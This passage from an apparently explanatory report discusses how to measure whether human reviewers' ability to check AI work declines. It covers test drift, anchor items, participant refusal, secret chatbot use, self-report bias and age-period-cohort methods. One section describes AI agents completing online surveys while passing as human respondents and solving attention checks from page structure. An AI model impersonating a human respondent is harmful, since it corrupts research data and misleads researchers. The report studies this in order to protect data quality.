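A reader commenting on RiotIQ's summary objects that people who no longer know the words have lost something real, and that statisticians shouldn't adjust it away. The reader has a point, since French adults in 2009 probably did know less of the material in the 1999 edition. But the claim was about intelligence, and adults in 1999 would presumably have struggled with things that everyone knew ten years later. The objection is more serious for oversight, because knowledge of the field is part of the skill.

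### A decline that passed the check

Some declines remain when researchers test for invariance. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* (Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues, 2024) used a puzzle test that 19,474 German students took alongside PISA in 2012, 2018 or 2022. The students had 14 minutes for 16 puzzles. Each puzzle showed three shapes in a sequence, and students picked the next two.

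Average scores fell by 0.38 SD over the ten years. Estimated underlying skill fell by 0.34 SD, or about 5 IQ points. Requiring the statistical model to treat each puzzle the same way in all three years lowered its fit (CFI) from 0.968 to 0.964, a drop well within the limit. Unlike the decline in France, this one therefore did not come from a few outdated puzzles. The puzzles also use abstract shapes, which have little cultural content that could become outdated.

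A change in test format could explain part of the decline that Oberleiter and colleagues attribute to a loss of ability rather than to the format. Students took the test on paper in 2012 and on a computer in 2018 and 2022, and 0.25 SD of the estimated decline came between 2012 and 2018. If working on a screen slowed every student slightly on every puzzle, all the puzzles would have become harder together, and a test of invariance can't distinguish that from a loss of ability. The decline of 0.09 SD between 2018 and 2022, when the format stayed the same, is a safer estimate of the change in students' ability. Chatbots didn't contribute to that decline, because the 2022 round came before ChatGPT.

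In Austria, scores on an invariant test rose. Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues (2024), in *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*, compared 1,392 people aged 14 to 85 tested in one of three rounds between 2005 and 2018. The later groups scored higher on every subtest, by 0.21 to 0.91 SD. The ages of the people tested or the kinds of question may explain the difference from Germany, but the Austrian gains are a reason not to treat the German teenagers' results as evidence of a general decline.

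### Anchor items and link error

Large testing programmes such as PISA replace some of their questions each time and repeat others, called anchor items, unchanged. If the 2027 reviewers answered 60 questions, the 2032 reviewers might get 30 of those and 30 new ones. Comparing the two groups' results on the repeated questions would show how much skill had changed. Once researchers knew the later group's skill on the 2027 scale, they could work out how hard the new questions were on that scale and use some of them as anchors in 2037.

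The method works only as well as the anchors hold still. *Putting the Flynn effect under the microscope* describes a mathematics test for American children on which pass rates for some questions rose by ten percentage points or more between 1986 and 2004, while for others they fell. Researchers who had happened to choose different questions as anchors would have found a different trend. Link error is the resulting uncertainty. If each anchor drifts at random, independently of the others, then

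link error = typical drift of one question ÷ √(number of anchors)

Suppose the difficulty of a question typically drifts by 0.3 SD of skill over five years. With 20 anchors the link error is 0.3 ÷ √20, or 0.067 SD. Chance differences between two samples of 2,000 people add about 0.032 SD. The two combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, and doubling the result gives the approximate margin of error:

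| Anchors | People tested each time | Margin of error for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,000 | ±0.15 SD |
| 20 | 200,000 | ±0.13 SD |
| 80 | 2,000 | ±0.09 SD |

Using four times as many anchor questions helps a lot in telling a change in skill from a change in the test, while testing a hundred times as many people hardly helps. This is fairly good news for measuring oversight, because there are few specialists to test but no fixed limit on the number of questions.

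The formula fails when the anchors drift in the same direction. Most of the questions that had aged in the French test had become harder, so adding more questions of the same kind would have made the estimate look more precise without correcting it.

Link error is the same for everyone who took the test, so it largely cancels when researchers compare how much two groups have changed. If scores on the same questions fell 0.2 SD more for reviewers in one profession than in another, the choice of anchor questions would not explain the gap unless the questions' difficulty had changed differently for the two professions.

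### Why oversight is a harder case

The mistakes that AI systems make change every year, so a test of whether people can spot them goes out of date faster than a puzzle made of triangles, which can stay in use for decades. Early users of chatbots often didn't know that the programs invent references, and many would have accepted a made-up citation. A reviewer who has read about lawyers being fined for submitting such citations will check for them straight away. The pass rate on a question containing a made-up citation would therefore rise even if people had become no better at finding errors in general.

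Each year's test could use the errors that AI systems are making at the time. This would keep the test up to date, but a lower score could mean either that people had become less skilled or that the errors had become harder to spot.

Old questions also leak. Suppose four of the 20 questions in the earlier example appear online, and their pass rate rises from 70% to 95%. The average score goes up by one point, enough to cancel out a real loss of a quarter of an SD. If people are allowed to use AI in part of the test, leaked questions can distort scores further, because the AI system may recall the answers from its training data.

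Test questions can go stale even when they are kept secret. Norway gave nearly every young man the same intelligence test from 1957 to 2008. Scores rose until 1993 and then fell, and *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal* discusses outdated vocabulary as a possible reason for the fall. Comparing brothers doesn't rule this out, because the younger brother takes the test a few years later, when its words are more dated. An oversight test would have the same problem if it used a bug planted in a programming library that developers have since abandoned.

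Sound reports can become dated too, and d′ depends on them as much as on faulty ones. Reviewers in 2032 might find the style of a 2027 AI report odd and distrust it. If they caught the same 50% of errors as before but flagged 10% of the sound reports instead of 5%, their d′ would drop from 1.645 to 1.28. A tester who checked only the faulty reports for differential item functioning would miss the cause.

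The hardest problem is that people who trained with AI may approach the task differently. Fox and Mitchum (2014), in *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores*, found something similar in an older setting without technology. They compared two cohorts of the same age, 20 years apart, on tests of continuing a series of letters or months. In a series like a-y-b-y-c-y-d-y, the repeated y makes the pattern easy to see. In a-b-b-a-c-d-d-c-e-f-f, no letter carries over from one group of four to the next, so people have to recognise that different letters play the same roles. Among people with the same overall ability, the later cohort did better on the more abstract kind, so equal scores did not mean that the two cohorts had the same mix of abilities.

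Reviewers who trained with AI might become better at judging whether an argument is coherent and worse at recalculating a total. Suppose their pass rate rises from 70% to 76% on questions about arguments and falls from 70% to 58% on questions about sums. On a 20-point test with 15 argument questions and five sums, their average score would rise by 0.3 points. With five argument questions and 15 sums, it would fall by 1.5 points. Either average would be accurate but would hide that one ability had improved while the other had declined, so the tester would have to report the two separately.

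### Keeping the scale steady

The basic remedy is to use overlapping sets of questions, but how they overlap matters. If testers replaced all the shared questions, or anchors, every year and linked each round only to the one before, the link errors would build up. With an error of 0.067 SD at each link, the uncertainty after ten links would be 0.067 × √10, or 0.21 SD, about as much as American IQ scores used to rise in a decade. Keeping a core of questions in every round avoids this build-up, though their difficulty has longer to drift. A sensible design would have both a permanent core and a changing set that overlaps from year to year, so that testers can check each against the other.

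The core could repeat the same types of error instead of the same texts. A flipped sign, a conclusion that doesn't follow from the table, and a test set that overlaps with the training data will still be mistakes in 2037, whichever AI system makes them. Testers could plant the same types of error in new material each time, which would prevent problems from leaks and outdated software. But a flipped sign may be easier to find in one report than in another. Before relying on a new version, testers would have to give it and the old one to comparable people in the same year and adjust for any difference in scores.

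A test limited to stable classes of error leaves out the new kinds of mistake that AI systems start to make. A programme would therefore need two scores, one for the stable classes and one for current errors. If the first held steady while the second fell, people would be failing to keep up with the systems, even though their own skill had not declined.

Re-testing old questions can show which ones have changed in difficulty. Testers could seal part of the 2027 test, leave it unused for ten years, and then give it to a new cohort alongside the questions in regular use. If the used questions had become easier relative to the sealed ones, leaks would be the likely reason. Testers could also invite some of the 2027 reviewers back, since the way a person answers a question can change over time. *Modeling repeated self-reported outcome data* (2021) calls this response shift and describes a model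 that separates it from fixed differences between groups. Returning reviewers would need questions they hadn't seen, because a planted error is much easier to find the second time.

When some questions have drifted anyway, researchers can settle for partial invariance. Andrzejewski and colleagues planned for this, although their data didn't require it. They would have found the question that worsened the fit most when its parameters were held equal across cohorts, let those parameters differ, and repeated the step until the CFI was back within 0.01. In the 20-question example, this procedure should pick out the five questions that had become harder. Results on the other 15 would then correctly show no change in skill.

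Partial invariance relies on most of the questions still measuring the skill in the same way. If 15 of the 20 had drifted together, the procedure might well flag the five that had not. It can also discard the evidence the test was meant to collect. Suppose the five questions asked reviewers to notice an unsuitable statistical method, and the pass rate fell because people who trained with AI had never learned to choose a suitable one. The procedure would free those five questions and report no decline, although the reviewers lacked a skill their job requires. The statistics are the same whether a question has become outdated or people have stopped learning what it tests.

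Separating these cases requires judging the content of the questions, preferably before anyone has seen the results. People who know the work could rate each question on how much it depends on things that go out of date, such as software, names and fashions in writing, and on whether the job still requires the knowledge it tests. If pass rates then fell mainly on the questions most likely to go out of date, as they did on the culture-bound subtests in France, the test would be the more likely cause. A drop on questions rated as still essential should count as a loss of skill, regardless of how it affects the model's fit. Publishing the trend with and without the drifting questions would show readers how much it depends on that judgement.

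All these checks require each person's answer to each question. Andrzejewski and colleagues could test for invariance only between 2011 and 2018, because they lacked answers to individual questions for the 2005 group. An organisation that begins testing its reviewers now should keep every answer and the exact material each person saw, including the reports that were sound.

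## What else could lower scores, or hide a fall?

An organisation that has kept every answer can check whether its questions have changed. Even if they haven't, the trend in scores can mislead, because the people who take the test, their effort and the help they get may change between rounds. Such changes can lower the average when nobody has lost skill, or hide a real loss.

### People who won't work without AI

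To measure unaided skill, testers have to take the AI away, and many people don't want to give it up. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had this problem when it tried to repeat a study of programmers. In the original, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), 16 experienced developers listed tasks they needed to do on their own projects. The researchers randomly chose whether each task could be done with AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

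The second study began in August 2025 with 10 of those developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. By February 2026 the researchers no longer trusted it, as they explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). More developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. When surveyed, 30% to 50% of the participants said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI. Another said working without AI was like walking across a city after getting used to Uber. Some developers submitted tasks but didn't finish the ones they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those.

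METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off, but its interviews and surveys suggested that developers' rising expectations of AI mattered more. Time was also harder to measure because developers often worked on something else while an AI agent ran.

In the raw results, AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both estimates are uncertain, and their ranges include a slowdown of up to 9%. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the study missed the people and tasks that AI helped most.

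With a test of unaided skill, it is harder to say which way refusals push the result. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 reviewers, half of them heavy users of AI and half light users. In 2027 they all take a test and average 70 points. In 2032, 60% of the heavy users and 20% of the light users refuse to take it, which leaves 200 heavy users and 400 light ones:

| What has happened by 2032 | Light users' average | Heavy users' average | Average of all 1,000 | Average of the 600 tested |
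|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users have lost skill | 70 | 60 | 65 | 66.7 |
| Nobody has lost skill, but the heavy users are the ablest staff | 65 | 75 | 70 | 68.3 |

If heavy users have lost skill, refusals to take the test make a fall of 5 points look like 3.3. Refusals can also produce an apparent fall of 1.7 points when nobody has got worse, if the heavy users are the most able staff. Both situations are plausible, because people who suspect they have lost a skill have a reason to avoid the test, and able people may be the quickest to take up a new tool.

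Skipping tasks is more likely to hide a fall. If a reviewer gets 80% of routine reports right and 40% of statistical ones, she should score 60% on a test with ten of each. If she skips five of the statistical reports and the tester counts only the reports she attempted, she should score 67%.

The error from refusals equals the share of people who refuse, multiplied by the difference in average skill between those who take the test and those who don't. If 40% refuse and the two groups could differ by half an SD in either direction, the result could be 0.2 SD too high or too low. That is as large as many of the changes testers would be looking for, and testing more people wouldn't reduce it. Testers can narrow the range by comparing the refusers' earlier scores and recorded AI use with everyone else's.

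METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, which could reduce refusals. An employer could also reduce them by making the test a normal part of the job. Another option METR lists is to have each developer use AI for all of their tasks or for none. This would stop developers choosing tasks to suit the rules, but would probably make more of them refuse to take part.

METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This design is good for comparing two tools, but it can't measure what people can do without AI.

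### Changes in who takes the test

The rules of a test can change who takes it. In spring 2026, Roberto Serrano, an economics professor at Brown University, offered a take-home midterm for the first time in his advanced course. Topaz and Bahl (2026) report in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* that enrolment, usually around 30, reached 86 after he announced the format. The average midterm mark was 96. Serrano suspected that students had used AI and announced a supervised final, and 27 students then dropped the course or skipped the final. About 22 of them had perfect marks on the midterm. The 59 who stayed averaged 48.8 on the final, while his previous classes had never averaged below 65.

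The class tripled in size when the professor announced a take-home exam, so it probably included many students who would not have signed up in another year. The drop from 65 or more to 48.8 therefore does not measure how much economics students had declined. The 27 departures may have raised the average, since those students might have scored even lower than the ones who stayed.

In a profession, such changes are slower and harder to notice. Suppose that in 2027 a firm has 500 senior reviewers who average 75 and 500 juniors who average 65, for an overall average of 70. AI then takes over much of the juniors' work, and the firm hires fewer of them. By 2032 it has 800 seniors who average 73 and 200 juniors who average 60. Both groups score lower than before, yet the overall average has risen slightly, to 70.4. Recalculating the 2032 average with the 2027 mix of seniors and juniors gives 66.5,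 a fall of 3.5 points.

A profession's average score can fall when it grows quickly and takes in people it would once have turned away. Migration can lower the average on a test that depends on the local language, even if the newcomers would judge the same reports well in their own. And if a country keeps more struggling teenagers in school, the average among those tested in school may fall even though teenagers as a whole have learned more.

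Recalculating the average score with the earlier mix of reviewers shows whether comparable reviewers have got better or worse. The unadjusted average still matters to anyone relying on the reviewers, because a firm with many beginners will miss more errors. A testing programme should publish both figures.

### Effort and speed

Few people try their hardest on a test that doesn't affect them, and even occasional guessing can considerably lower d′, the measure of how well reviewers separate faulty from sound work. Reviewers who catch 50% of errors and wrongly flag 5% of sound reports have a d′ of 1.645. If they flip a coin on one report in ten, they still catch 50% of errors, but their false alarms rise to 9.5%. Their d′ drops to about 1.31, nearly the same as in the earlier example of reviewers who had lost skill.

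Losing a tool can itself discourage people. In the second fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who had mainly asked the AI for answers skipped 13% of the final problems, compared with 7% in the control group. They solved 65%, compared with 77%. If they had skipped only 7% and done as well on the extra problems as on those they attempted, they would have solved about 69%, so skipping would account for a little over a third of the gap. The true share is probably smaller, because people tend to skip the problems they find hardest.

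Testers can spot the worst guessing from response times, since nobody can check a two-page report in eight seconds. They could also pay a randomly chosen half of the reviewers for correct answers in every round. If scores fell only in the unpaid half, the cause would probably be reduced effort. But paying people gives them more reason to cheat, so the paid half would need supervision. To check whether frustration had lowered scores, testers could retest some reviewers the next day, once they had got used to working alone.

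Testers can't use any of these checks to determine whether a loss of effort is harmless. Persistence is part of oversight skill, and a reviewer who gives up on the test may also give up partway through a real report. The OECD's checks on tiredness and careless answering in PISA had a similar limit. If reviewers work hard when they are paid for right answers and carelessly when they aren't, testers would next need to find out which is closer to how those reviewers normally work.

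### New formats, old pupils

Moving a test from paper to screen can shift everyone's scores at once, as may have happened to the German students whose puzzle scores fell most when the test moved to computers. The change is likely to lower scores at first, but by less as people get used to the new format. In an oversight test, reviewers who are used to questioning a report in a chat window may similarly struggle with a plain document, even if they are good at finding errors.

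The best check is to give a random group the old format in the year of the change. This takes a lot of people, since the margin of error for the difference is about 0.14 SD with 400 people in each format and about 0.06 SD with 2,000. Testers would also have to repeat the comparison in later rounds, because the effect of a format may change as people become more or less familiar with it.

Practice from repeated testing raises scores. If reviewers gain 0.2 SD from practice, a real loss of 0.2 SD will look like no change. They may also learn the tester's habits. A reviewer who knows that each set contains five planted errors will keep looking until she has found five, so the number should vary. Testing some new people in every round, and comparing them with similar people who have taken the test before, would show how much of the score is due to practice.

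The pandemic may lower scores for certain birth years long after it ended. Someone who was 12 in 2020 will be 24 in 2032, and may be a new reviewer by then. If lost schooling is the cause, the dip should move up through the age groups and leave later cohorts unaffected. Children who started school at six in 2022 will be 15 in 2031. If their scores are back to normal, the pandemic will look like the better explanation for the earlier losses. If their scores are lower still, something besides the pandemic must be involved, though not necessarily AI.

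Phones and short videos are harder to rule out because their use has grown alongside AI, often among the same people. A decline that began before late 2022 can't have started with chatbots, but AI could have become the cause later. Comparing skills can also help, because screen habits should make people worse at getting through long texts of any kind, while having AI do the statistics should mainly weaken people's statistical skills. But the experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that AI may also make people less persistent in general, which would make the two causes harder to tell apart.

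### Secret use of AI

In an unsupervised test, people can open a chatbot in another window. Suppose that in 2027 people working alone average 70, while 5% of test-takers secretly use AI and average 95. The overall average is about 71. By 2032, the average for people working alone has dropped to 65, but 30% of test-takers now use AI. The overall average rises to 74, and the testers wrongly conclude that skill is improving.

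How often participants use AI depends heavily on where researchers find them. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey about drones on two websites that pay people to take part in research. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific of using AI, and 83.7% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In a study described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies contained text that a chatbot had probably written, compared with about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Prolific paid for that study and made the detection tool, so it had an interest in the result. In online jobs that involve a lot of writing, reported use is close to a third, according to *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*. A testing programme that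 changed its supplier of participants between rounds could therefore find a large trend caused only by that change.

Xu and Malkin detected AI use mainly by recording when people copied a question and pasted in text from elsewhere. They also asked people directly, but nobody on Prolific admitted using AI. Discarding the fastest responses would not have helped, because the suspected AI users, if anything, took longer than the others. AI use would be harder to detect on a multiple-choice test, since a person can read the chatbot's answer and click the matching option without pasting anything. For written answers, *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (2026) reports that automated AI detectors have limitations and that researchers still need to inspect suspicious responses by hand.

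Only 67% of the suspected AI users correctly answered a question that checked whether they had understood the survey, compared with 91% of the others. This is weak evidence that secret AI use lowers scores, because the comparison is largely between two websites. By the study's figures, about 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, and nearly all the others came from Prolific. Chatbots answered the question correctly when Xu and Malkin tried them, and the researchers suspect that people had clicked through it without reading.

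A better reason to expect lower scores on some oversight tests is that they may contain errors AI systems tend to miss. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, using questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the AI answered correctly about a third as often as people without it, and almost never said they didn't know. Rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones made them rely on the AI less, but they were still less willing to admit ignorance than people without it. Secret use of AI could therefore raise scores when AI can find the errors and lower them when it can't.

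Simple measures to stop participants using AI work only partly. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they found no sign that anyone had, but only four people (8%) in the original group had shown signs of using it. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected use, but it stayed above a quarter, and 29% of participants then gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy.

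AI agents could make the problem worse by completing whole surveys. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one whose answers passed for a person's. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) adds that agents can solve some attention checks from clues in the web page's structure, without careful reading. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing a survey's checks once is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a panel that tracks its members over time. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound, and nobody has shown that agents are common on well-run panels. Xu and Malkin found none in their 2025 data, and the agents they tested often said they were AI and declined to answer. A programme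 meant to run for 20 years can't assume this will continue.

The most reliable check is to test some of the same people again under supervision, with similar questions. People who do well in one setting should generally do well in the other. Topaz and Bahl cite a pooled analysis that found a correlation of 0.58 between supervised and unsupervised scores. In the Brown class it was 0.06, so take-home marks barely predicted supervised exam marks. Topaz and Bahl stress that this doesn't prove cheating, because the two exams may have tested different material, which is why the questions need to be similar. Answer times can also help. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that answer times fell after ChatGPT's release on the kinds of maths problem that chatbots handle well, but only in unsupervised assessments.

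### Why testers can't just ask people

The 2025 study by Becker and colleagues is a strong argument against relying on reviewers to report whether they are getting worse, even though asking them would be much cheaper than testing them. Before starting, the developers in the study expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but it had added 19%. The study was small, and the true slowdown could have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. But the developers got the direction wrong even though they were professionals who had worked on their projects for five years on average and were judging tasks they had just finished.

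The slowdown result is now out of date, because the developers were using tools from early 2025 and METR's later results point to a speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence was ambiguous, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it.

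People's judgement of their own gains may not have improved as much as the tools. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their estimates of the gain in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. Looking back, they put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025, when METR was running the experiment that found a slowdown. The survey covered different people and asked about value as well as speed, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But METR looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of ten times or more, and was confident that the two whose work it could see were exaggerating. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed about the survey replied.

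Reviewers may find it even harder to judge their own skill than their speed, since they rarely learn which errors they missed. In the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people's confidence nearly doubled while their accuracy fell sharply, so a survey asking them to rate their own skill would have shown an improvement.

Self-reports of AI use can also be inaccurate, which matters when comparing heavy users with light ones. In three studies with 2,691 people, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *The efficiency-gain illusion* that people used AI more than they thought and overestimated the time it saved them. Simple questions about a session that has just ended may be more reliable. Of the 37 people who told Liu and colleagues that they hadn't used the AI, about five in six had sent it no messages.

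Surveys could still show a trend if people always misjudged themselves by the same amount, but the error may change as people learn about the research. METR hopes to survey the same participants repeatedly, partly to compare their forecasts with what they report later. Its own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 study. Reviewers who read articles about deskilling may likewise start to report that they are losing their skills, whether or not they are.

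| Confound | Effect on the measured trend | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal to work without AI | Up or down | Compare refusers' earlier scores and AI use with those of people tested |
| Skipping difficult questions | Up if skipped questions don't count, down if they count as wrong | Calculate the score both ways |
| Change in who takes the test | Up or down | Recalculate with the earlier mix of people |
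| Less effort, more guessing | Down | Record response times and pay a random half for correct answers |
| Frustration at losing the tool | Down | Retest some people the next day |
| Move from paper to screen | Usually down at first, then up as people adjust | Give a random group the old format |
| Practice from earlier tests | Up | Compare with similar people taking the test for the first time |
| Pandemic schooling | Down for certain birth years | See whether the dip moves up through the age groups |
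| Phones and other screen habits | Down | Look at the trend before late 2022, and compare skills people hand to AI with skills they don't |
| Secret use of AI | Usually up, but down on errors that AI misses | Retest some of the same people under supervision |
| Self-reports used in place of tests | Up or down | Compare them with test scores and usage logs |

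## How can a decline be traced to AI?

Even if a testing programme has dealt with all these confounds and reviewers' unaided scores are still falling, AI is only one possible cause. Reviewers also grow older, their work changes in other ways, and people with a different education replace those who retire. To attribute the decline to AI, researchers need a comparison in which exposure to AI differs and everything else is as similar as possible.

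### Age, year and birth year

Epidemiologists met a similar problem in the 1930s when they tried to explain changes in tuberculosis deaths. *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* (Fosse and Winship, 2019) reviews the attempts to solve it since then. An age effect is a change over a person's life, such as growing experience. A period effect comes from what happens in particular years, and a cohort effect comes from younger people who differ from the older ones they replace. AI would cause a period effect if it made working reviewers rusty, and a cohort effect if it stopped trainees from learning to check.

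Data alone can't fully separate the three, because a person's birth year is always the year of the test minus their age. Imagine a programme that tests reviewers aged 30, 40 and 50 every ten years and gets these average scores:

| | Tested in 2027 | Tested in 2037 | Tested in 2047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 30 | 70 (born 1997) | 67 (born 2007) | 64 (born 2017) |
| Age 40 | 70 (born 1987) | 67 (born 1997) | 64 (born 2007) |
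| Age 50 | 70 (born 1977) | 67 (born 1987) | 64 (born 1997) |

At least three explanations fit all nine scores exactly. The numbers are points gained or lost per decade:

| Explanation | Growing a decade older | A decade passing | Being born a decade later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's skill fades as the years pass | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Skill fades with age, and each cohort starts out weaker | −3 | 0 | −3 |
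| Experience helps and each cohort starts out stronger, but the passing years do more harm | +3 | −6 | +3 |

There are infinitely many more. Write the score as

score = constant + a × age + p × year + c × birth year

and then add any number v to a and c while subtracting it from p. The predicted score changes by v × (age − year + birth year). The bracket is always zero, so the prediction stays the same whatever v is.

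An employer would want to know whether everyone's skill is fading or each cohort is starting out weaker, because working reviewers need more practice in the first case and the training needs to change in the second.

*Thinking Clearly About Age, Period, and Cohort Effects* stresses that the problem arises however many observations researchers have, and even when they follow several cohorts over time. Following people born in 1997 from 2027 to 2047 would show them losing 3 points a decade, but it couldn't separate the effect of growing older from the effect of living through those decades. Testing again in 2057 wouldn't help either, because all three explanations predict that 30-year-olds will score 61.

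### What extra assumptions can add

Researchers can narrow the range of explanations by making a modest assumption about one of the effects. In the example, the scores imply that a + p = −3 and p + c = −3. Suppose that reviewers between 30 and 50 would not get worse with age if nothing else changed, so that a is zero or more. Then p must be −3 or lower and c must be zero or more. This means that changes over calendar time lower reviewers' scores by at least 3 points a decade, and that later cohorts start out no weaker than earlier ones, which rules out worse training as the explanation.

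*Digital exclusion among middle-aged and older adults in China* (2026) applies this method to three national surveys to find the largest and smallest effects of age, period and cohort that fit both the data and the researchers' assumptions. Fosse and Winship report that such bounds can be nearly as informative as a single estimate. They prefer bounds to several standard techniques that produce a single estimate, because those techniques often rely on untested assumptions with little basis in theory. The bounds are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them. For example, if the best reviewers tend to become managers in their forties, reviewers may seem to get worse with age even though no individual does.

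Sudden changes are easier to interpret than steady trends. *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023) explains that only the straight-line parts of the age, period and cohort effects get mixed up, and that researchers can separate the bends. For example, scores at every age might fall by 1 point a decade until 2022 and by 3 points a decade after that. Researchers could subtract any number v from both period slopes and offset it in the age and cohort slopes. The period slopes would then be −1 − v and −3 − v, but the difference between them would still be 2 points. Researchers could therefore be confident that something after 2022 was lowering scores by an extra 2 points a decade.

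Chatbots arrived at a known time, which helps in tracing a decline to AI. If a tool erodes working people's skills, the trend in skill should shift at every age within the same few years. If the cause is a change in training, the shift should begin with people born in a certain year and reach older age groups later. Researchers can see a shift only if they were testing before it happened, so a test of oversight skill that starts in 2027 will have missed it in professions that already use AI heavily.

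The method also assumes that the three effects add together. If a tool harms young reviewers more than older ones, researchers have more unknowns to estimate and need more assumptions.

Fosse and Winship recommend measuring the suspected cause directly where possible, because a calendar year is only a proxy for whatever changed during it. For oversight, that means recording how much each person uses AI and how much checking they still do themselves.

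### Norwegian brothers

If everyone takes a test at the same age, ageing can't explain a trend in the scores. Norway tests most of its young men for military service at around 18. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2018) links the scores of men born between 1962 and 1991 to official registers that show which of them were brothers.

According to Reason's *People Are Getting Dumber*, the average IQ of Norwegian men rose from 99.5 for those born in 1962 to 102.3 for those born in 1975. It then fell to 99.4 for those born in 1989 and was 99.7 for those born in 1991. The sample included only men born in Norway to two Norwegian-born parents, so immigration could not have changed the average directly.

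Another possible explanation was that less able parents were having more children. Bratsberg and Rogeberg tested this by comparing brothers, who have the same parents. Younger brothers usually score a little lower than older ones. Suppose the gap is usually 2 points for brothers three years apart. If scores are rising by 0.2 points a year for reasons that affect everyone, the younger brother gains 0.6 points and the gap shrinks to 1.4. If scores are falling by 0.33 points a year for such reasons, the gap grows to about 3. If the average were falling only because less able parents had more children, the gap would stay at 2.

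The gap did shrink among men born before 1975 and grow among those born later. The estimated trends within families were almost the same as those between families:

| Men born | Change per year within families | Change per year between families |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 to 1975 | +0.20 IQ points | +0.18 IQ points |
| 1975 to 1991 | −0.33 IQ points | −0.34 IQ points |

The decline is equivalent to about 0.22 SD a decade.

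The close match depends partly on statistical adjustments. Bratsberg (2019), in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, describes a simpler calculation using all the available scores. It also showed a rise and a fall within families, but the fall was much smaller than the one between families. The two matched after the researchers limited the comparison to families whose first two children were boys and made three corrections. They allowed for the tendency of a top scorer's brother to score closer to average, for changes over time in how parents raise younger children, and for missing scores. More men had no score towards the end of the period, and these men tended to have low-scoring brothers, so the true decline was steeper than the recorded averages suggested. Refusals could similarly hide a loss of skill among reviewers.

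Since both methods found a decline within families, a changing mix of families is very unlikely to be the main cause. That rules out genetic explanations and those based on things brothers share, such as their parents' education. The researchers also found that less able men were having fewer children than others. But the comparison doesn't identify the cause. Worse schooling, new media habits, poorer health, indirect effects of immigration and outdated test vocabulary would all fit the results.

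The Norwegian scores also don't distinguish period effects from cohort effects. Men born in 1975 took the test in about 1993, so either a change in primary schools in the 1980s or a change in teenagers' habits in the 1990s could have produced the same curve.

A profession could compare people who graduated from the same course in different years but had similar grades on entry. If the 2032 graduates checked AI work less well than the 2027 graduates, a weaker intake would be an unlikely reason. The course might have changed, though, with or without AI.

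### Two trends that cancel out

Test editions also change over time. *To g or Not to g?* (Giangrande, Womack and colleagues, 2026) estimated the effects of birth date and test edition together. It used records of 1,187 twins from the Louisville area in Kentucky, each tested at up to five ages between 7 and 15. The testing ran from 1957 to 1999, and in that time the publisher of the Wechsler children's IQ test released two new editions.

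Each new edition of the test reset the average to 100, so the same performance earned a lower score. Among children of the same age and birth date, those who took a newer edition scored between 3.5 and 5.9 points lower. Among children of the same age who took the same edition, those born a decade later scored about 3 points higher. A child born ten years later who took the next edition would therefore have scored about 2 points lower, even though children were getting better at the test. Someone who looked only at the scores could have mistaken this improvement for a decline.

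Giangrande and colleagues could separate the effect of birth year from the effect of test edition because children born at about the same time took different editions, and some took more than one. This is another reason for an oversight programme to use its old and new tests side by side for a few years. If every reviewer switches to a new test in 2032 and a powerful AI tool comes out that year, nobody will be able to tell whether the test or the tool lowered the scores.

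The two measures give different results for which abilities rose most. The drops between editions suggest larger gains on puzzles and other practical tasks than on verbal ones, while the comparison of birth dates shows nearly equal gains (2.9 and 3.1 points a decade). Giangrande and colleagues assumed measurement invariance without testing it, so changes in the tests may explain some of the difference. The gain for later birth dates could also be partly a period effect, because children born later took the tests later, and adjusting scores for age doesn't change that.

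### Lost skill and skill never formed

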